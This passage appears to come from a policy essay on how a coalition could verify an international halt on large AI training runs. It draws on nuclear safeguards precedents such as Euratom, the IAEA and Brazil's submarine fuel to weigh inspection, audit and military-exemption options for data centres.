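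**Shared instruments** would give China continuous evidence without it having to send anyone into the building. A sealed meter could send the same signed readings to Beijing and to the coalition's inspectors. Each side would suspect a meter built by the other, so they could build the meters together. Or the coalition could supply 20 and let Chinese engineers choose 10 at random to take apart before installing the others. If the coalition had tampered with five, the chance that all five escaped inspection would be only about 2%. If it had tampered with just one, the chance would be 50%, so China would want to repeat the test.

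**An outside auditor** could see the most while revealing the least to China. Under INFCIRC/193, the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential, and it examines especially sensitive designs on Euratom's premises if asked. Euratom can object to individual inspectors, but if repeated objections hold up inspections, the IAEA's board can step in. An auditor for the AI halt could work under similar rules, with staff from countries that both China and the coalition accepted.

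The auditor would need to repeat some of the coalition's checks at sites it chose itself. If the coalition had falsified its findings at 10 of 500 data centres, an auditor who rechecked 50 at random would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If it had lied about only one, the chance would be 10%. Random checks would therefore be much more likely to expose widespread dishonesty than to find one protected company. The auditor should visit the largest data centres every time, because they can finish a forbidden run fastest, and choose the rest at random.

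None of these methods would find a data centre that the coalition had left off the list. To find one, the auditor would need something like the Additional Protocol. It would receive reports on chip factories and planned power connections, and could visit undeclared places at short notice. China could then send the auditor a suspicious satellite image instead of making a public accusation. The auditor could also investigate tips from Chinese spies without revealing the source.

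China would probably have to accept the same checks in return. The two sides could start with harmless ones, each opening a few data centres for chip counts before installing meters or admitting auditors. If either side stopped cooperating, the other could stop too without having revealed much.

The coalition could not expect China to accept outside inspection while the allies inspected only themselves. In 1967 Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear states objected to a similar imbalance in the draft NPT, which required IAEA safeguards only for countries without nuclear weapons. According to the US State Department, those negotiations led to the 1977 agreement in which the United States accepted IAEA safeguards. That agreement was meant to satisfy friendly countries, and it let the United States choose which activities to open to inspection. China would be unlikely to accept the same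 terms for data centres, because a country with a secret training programme would open only the data centres that were not involved in it.

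## Military computing and unequal members

Allies would face a similar problem among themselves if each could close its military data centres to the others. Armed forces have good reasons to want this, since a classified data centre's size and location can be secret, and even a power meter might show when intelligence analysts were unusually busy. Nuclear inspectors have worked around military exemptions for decades, but those exemptions rely on properties of uranium that chips don't share. An AI coalition would also have to apply its exemption in a group where one member, the United States, has most of the data centres.

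### What Euratom leaves out

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty forbids inspectors from treating nuclear material differently because of its intended use. It exempts material for defence needs, but only while the material is undergoing special processing for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Uranium that a government intends for weapons therefore stays under inspection until the special processing begins.

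Euratom exempts weapons material, so its inspectors visit France's power stations but not its weapons. Mildenstein explains in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that Euratom, unlike the IAEA, applies the same rules to states with and without nuclear weapons. France is not obliged to accept IAEA safeguards, but Euratom inspects its civil material, just as it inspects Germany's. Germany has no weapons material to exempt, so all its nuclear material is under inspection.

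In April 2005 the European Court of Justice gave military activities a much broader exclusion. Britain's defence ministry had run the Jason reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich from 1962 to 1996, for training and for research on submarine propulsion. When Britain decommissioned it, the Commission demanded data on the disposal of its radioactive waste under Article 37, arguing that the public needed protection from radiation whatever its source. Britain replied that the treaty covered only civil uses.

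The judges agreed with Britain. The treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same states signed on the same day, had clauses protecting national defence, but the Euratom Treaty had none. The judges concluded that military activities were outside the Euratom Treaty altogether. According to NEI Magazine, they did not rule out the Commission demanding the data under another treaty power, with the Council's support.

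The Court inferred a broad military exemption partly from what the treaty did not mention. Although the case was about waste rather than Article 84, it suggests that an AI halt agreement should state that its training limit applies to armed forces and intelligence agencies, even if it gives them special inspection rules.

### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

Brazil wants to exempt some uranium from ordinary inspection while still accounting for it. Its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine that would carry only conventional weapons. In a paper for an NPT conference, Brazil (2022) noted that the treaty does not prohibit naval reactors and that they are a peaceful use under ABACC's founding agreement. Article 13 of the four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA provides for "special procedures" while nuclear material is in use in a submarine or a prototype.

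The two agencies and Brazil have not yet settled these procedures, but Brazil has described part of the plan. ABACC would record the total quantity and composition of the material in naval use, while Brazil would keep sensitive details of the reactor and its operation secret. Used fuel would go into a cooling pool and then into dry storage, where ordinary inspection would resume. The IAEA (2023) wants the arrangement to support a credible conclusion that nobody has diverted the fuel.

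Squassoni and Fite predicted in 2005 that it would be hard to settle how naval fuel could leave safeguards, and negotiations have been slow. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin the talks, according to the IAEA (2024), and submitted its first proposal the following May. Brazil says it has regularly consulted both agencies since 2022. Japan's *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント* (2025) noted that the technical discussions had accelerated and that the IAEA was regularly verifying design information.

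Brazil's talks with the IAEA still had no deadline in March 2026, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). Some IAEA officials thought Brazil could resolve the matter by accepting an additional protocol. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, opposed this and said Brazil could not negotiate over anything that compromised its defence. Any agreement would go to the IAEA's board, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Australia is negotiating a comparable arrangement for its own planned submarines.

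Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the submarine is not due until 2038. But the navy hopes to have a prototype reactor running on land within about five years, and the special procedures would cover that too. The submarine programme is slow enough to give negotiators time to argue about secrecy. Members of an AI halt would have to agree on rules for their military data centres before the halt began, because the chips would already be running.

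### Why a chip is harder to exempt than uranium

Under Article 84, uranium has to undergo special processing before it leaves inspection, which gives inspectors a clear point at which to record it. A chip needs no such processing, so a government could move it into a classified building or assign it to military work without moving it. Armed forces also rent computing from commercial cloud companies, so classified and civilian work may share a building.

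Nuclear exemptions also leave some barriers in place. France already has nuclear weapons, so exempting its weapons material does not let it do anything that Euratom forbids. Brazil says its submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Brazil also has no reprocessing plant and no plans for one, so it could not extract plutonium from the used fuel. A classified data centre, by contrast, could carry out an entire forbidden training run with the chips it already had.

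When submarine fuel eventually comes back, inspectors can compare it with the record of what left, allowing for what the reactor consumed, so they have a chance of discovering a diversion years later. They can't check military chips this way, because a chip that returns from service shows no trace of what it computed.

Even a small exemption could defeat the halt. If a member with a million H100-equivalents exempted 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at half speed. That is enough for 158 training runs at the ban threshold, or about 40 the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Other members might still learn of such runs through intelligence or an insider, but their inspectors would not help detect them.

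An unlimited military exemption would also make the records of civilian chips less reliable. If 300 chips disappeared from a commercial data centre, the government could say that its armed forces had taken them and that the details were secret. The coalition would at least have to count every chip entering and leaving military use, as ABACC would do with Brazil's naval fuel.

### What reciprocity means when one member has most of the chips

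Public figures on who has AI chips are incomplete. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15%. Their data ended in March 2025 and covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are only a rough guide to today's distribution. If they are about right, the United States would have about 88% of the computing power in a coalition of every country except China, and a larger share in a smaller coalition.

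ABACC could treat its two members alike because they had similar nuclear programmes. An AI coalition would have to decide what to make equal. For example, a coalition of ten members might have 100 large data centres, with 88 in the United States and 12 spread among the other nine members.

| Rule | Visits to the United States each year | Visits to a member with one site |
|---|---|---|
| 20 visits per member | 20, or about one per site every four years | 20 |
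| 4 visits per site | 352 | 4 |

The first rule treats governments equally but gives American data centres very little scrutiny. MIRI's proposed limit of 20 challenge inspections per country would have the same bias, although routine monitoring would partly offset it. The second rule makes a hidden training run about equally likely to be discovered wherever it takes place. It is therefore better for a halt, even though it sends 88% of the inspectors' visits to one country.

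Cross-inspection would be a heavy burden on the smaller members. If each data centre needed a team of four and nobody could inspect their own country, the nine smaller members would have to supply 352 inspectors, or about 39 each. The United States would need only 48 to inspect everyone else's data centres. Some of the nine might not have 39 suitable people, which is another reason for them to pool their inspectors.

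A data centre's location also doesn't fully show whose secrets an inspection would expose. If an American company owned a data centre in Norway, Norway would have to let the inspectors in, but the secrets inside would be American. Counting such sites as Norwegian would make the arrangement look more equal than it was.

The smaller members could offer access to other parts of the chip supply. American inspectors might check Dutch factories that make chipmaking machines or South Korean factories that make memory, and use the records to find chips missing from the coalition's accounts. Washington would get useful information in return for opening its data centres. Members with neither chip factories nor many data centres would have little to offer except inspectors and their own compliance with the same rules.

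### Three ways to treat military data centres

A coalition could refuse any exemption, allow a limited number of sealed military chips, or send allied inspectors with security clearances to classified sites. These remedies and the demands below are inferences from nuclear and intelligence practice.

| Remedy | What the largest member must accept | What smaller members must accept |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Ordinary inspectors in all its classified data centres | The same access to their own sites, and a duty to protect American military secrets |
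| Capped and sealed allowance | A declared total of military chips, and limits on how it connects them | Work they cannot see, probably on mostly American chips |
| Cleared allied inspectors | Foreign nationals inside secret sites | Reports that omit most of what the inspectors saw |

Allowing **no exemption** for military computing would give the clearest assurance. Brazil's navy offers a partial precedent, since it already lets ABACC and the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants. Brazil calls them the only military facilities in the world under IAEA safeguards. But Brazil hid its centrifuges at Resende from inspectors. Inspecting a classified data centre would risk exposing more, because its software may reveal military plans as well as technology.

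The rule would formally apply to all members equally but would burden some far more than others. A country with no military AI clusters would give up nothing, whereas the United States would have to open many sensitive sites or close them. A military that could not accept inspectors would also have an incentive to leave a data centre undeclared, and the coalition would then lose even its count of the chips there.

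**A capped and sealed allowance** would keep military chips in the accounts. But if the cap were the only safeguard, it would have to be tiny, because 63 H100s running at half speed could finish a forbidden training run in a year. Few armed forces would accept an allowance that small.

The coalition could allow more chips if it limited the connections between them. The network restriction that Scher and Thiergart describe uses groups of 128 chips, each of which could still finish a forbidden run in six months, while a group of 16 would need four years. An allowance of 10,000 chips would form 625 groups of 16, with links between groups too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Each group would have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. Armed forces could therefore keep using large existing models without a cluster suited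 to training new ones.

Inspectors would count the chips and check the cabling before any secret data arrived. They would seal the connections, return to check the seals, and handle the removal of broken chips, all without needing to see the secret work. But the seals would have to survive maintenance, and a government that controlled the building would have plenty of time to look for ways around them.

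The members would also have to agree on how to divide the allowance. Suppose the ten members have a million chips, divided in the same proportions as the data centres. If each could exempt 1% of its chips, the United States could exempt 8,800 and an average smaller member about 133. If each could exempt 1,000 chips, the total would still be 10,000, but an average smaller member could exempt 7.5% of its chips and the United States only 0.1%. The percentage rule would fit military needs better, although it would leave most of the unseen computing in the United States.

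Cleared allied inspectors could check more than seals. The Five Eyes partners already give liaison officers access to parts of each other's intelligence agencies, so they have experience admitting cleared foreigners to secret sites. An inspector could confirm that the chips matched the declaration and examine records of the jobs run on them, then tell the coalition only whether the site complied. Smaller members would have to trust that finding without seeing the evidence.

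If Washington alone granted clearances to inspectors, it could exclude anyone likely to ask difficult questions. Euratom avoids this by consulting a state only once about each inspector. A coalition could let each member reject some candidates but not all, and withdraw the exemption from any site that no inspector could enter. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands might need new security agreements before their nationals could take part. Until then, the United States could choose inspectors only from its closest intelligence partners, and the other members would have to rely on those inspectors.

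The best arrangement would probably combine the sealed allowance with cleared inspectors. It would keep the content of military work secret without exempting anyone from the training limit. The United States would have to reveal how many military chips it had and let a few allied specialists check them. That is a large concession, but much smaller than opening every classified system. Smaller members would have to supply people with rare technical skills and accept short reports.

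The coalition would still need to shrink the sealed groups over time. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, within three years 16 chips could do in under two months what now takes them four years. Each member would therefore have to agree in advance to let inspectors back into its classified buildings to divide the groups again or remove chips.
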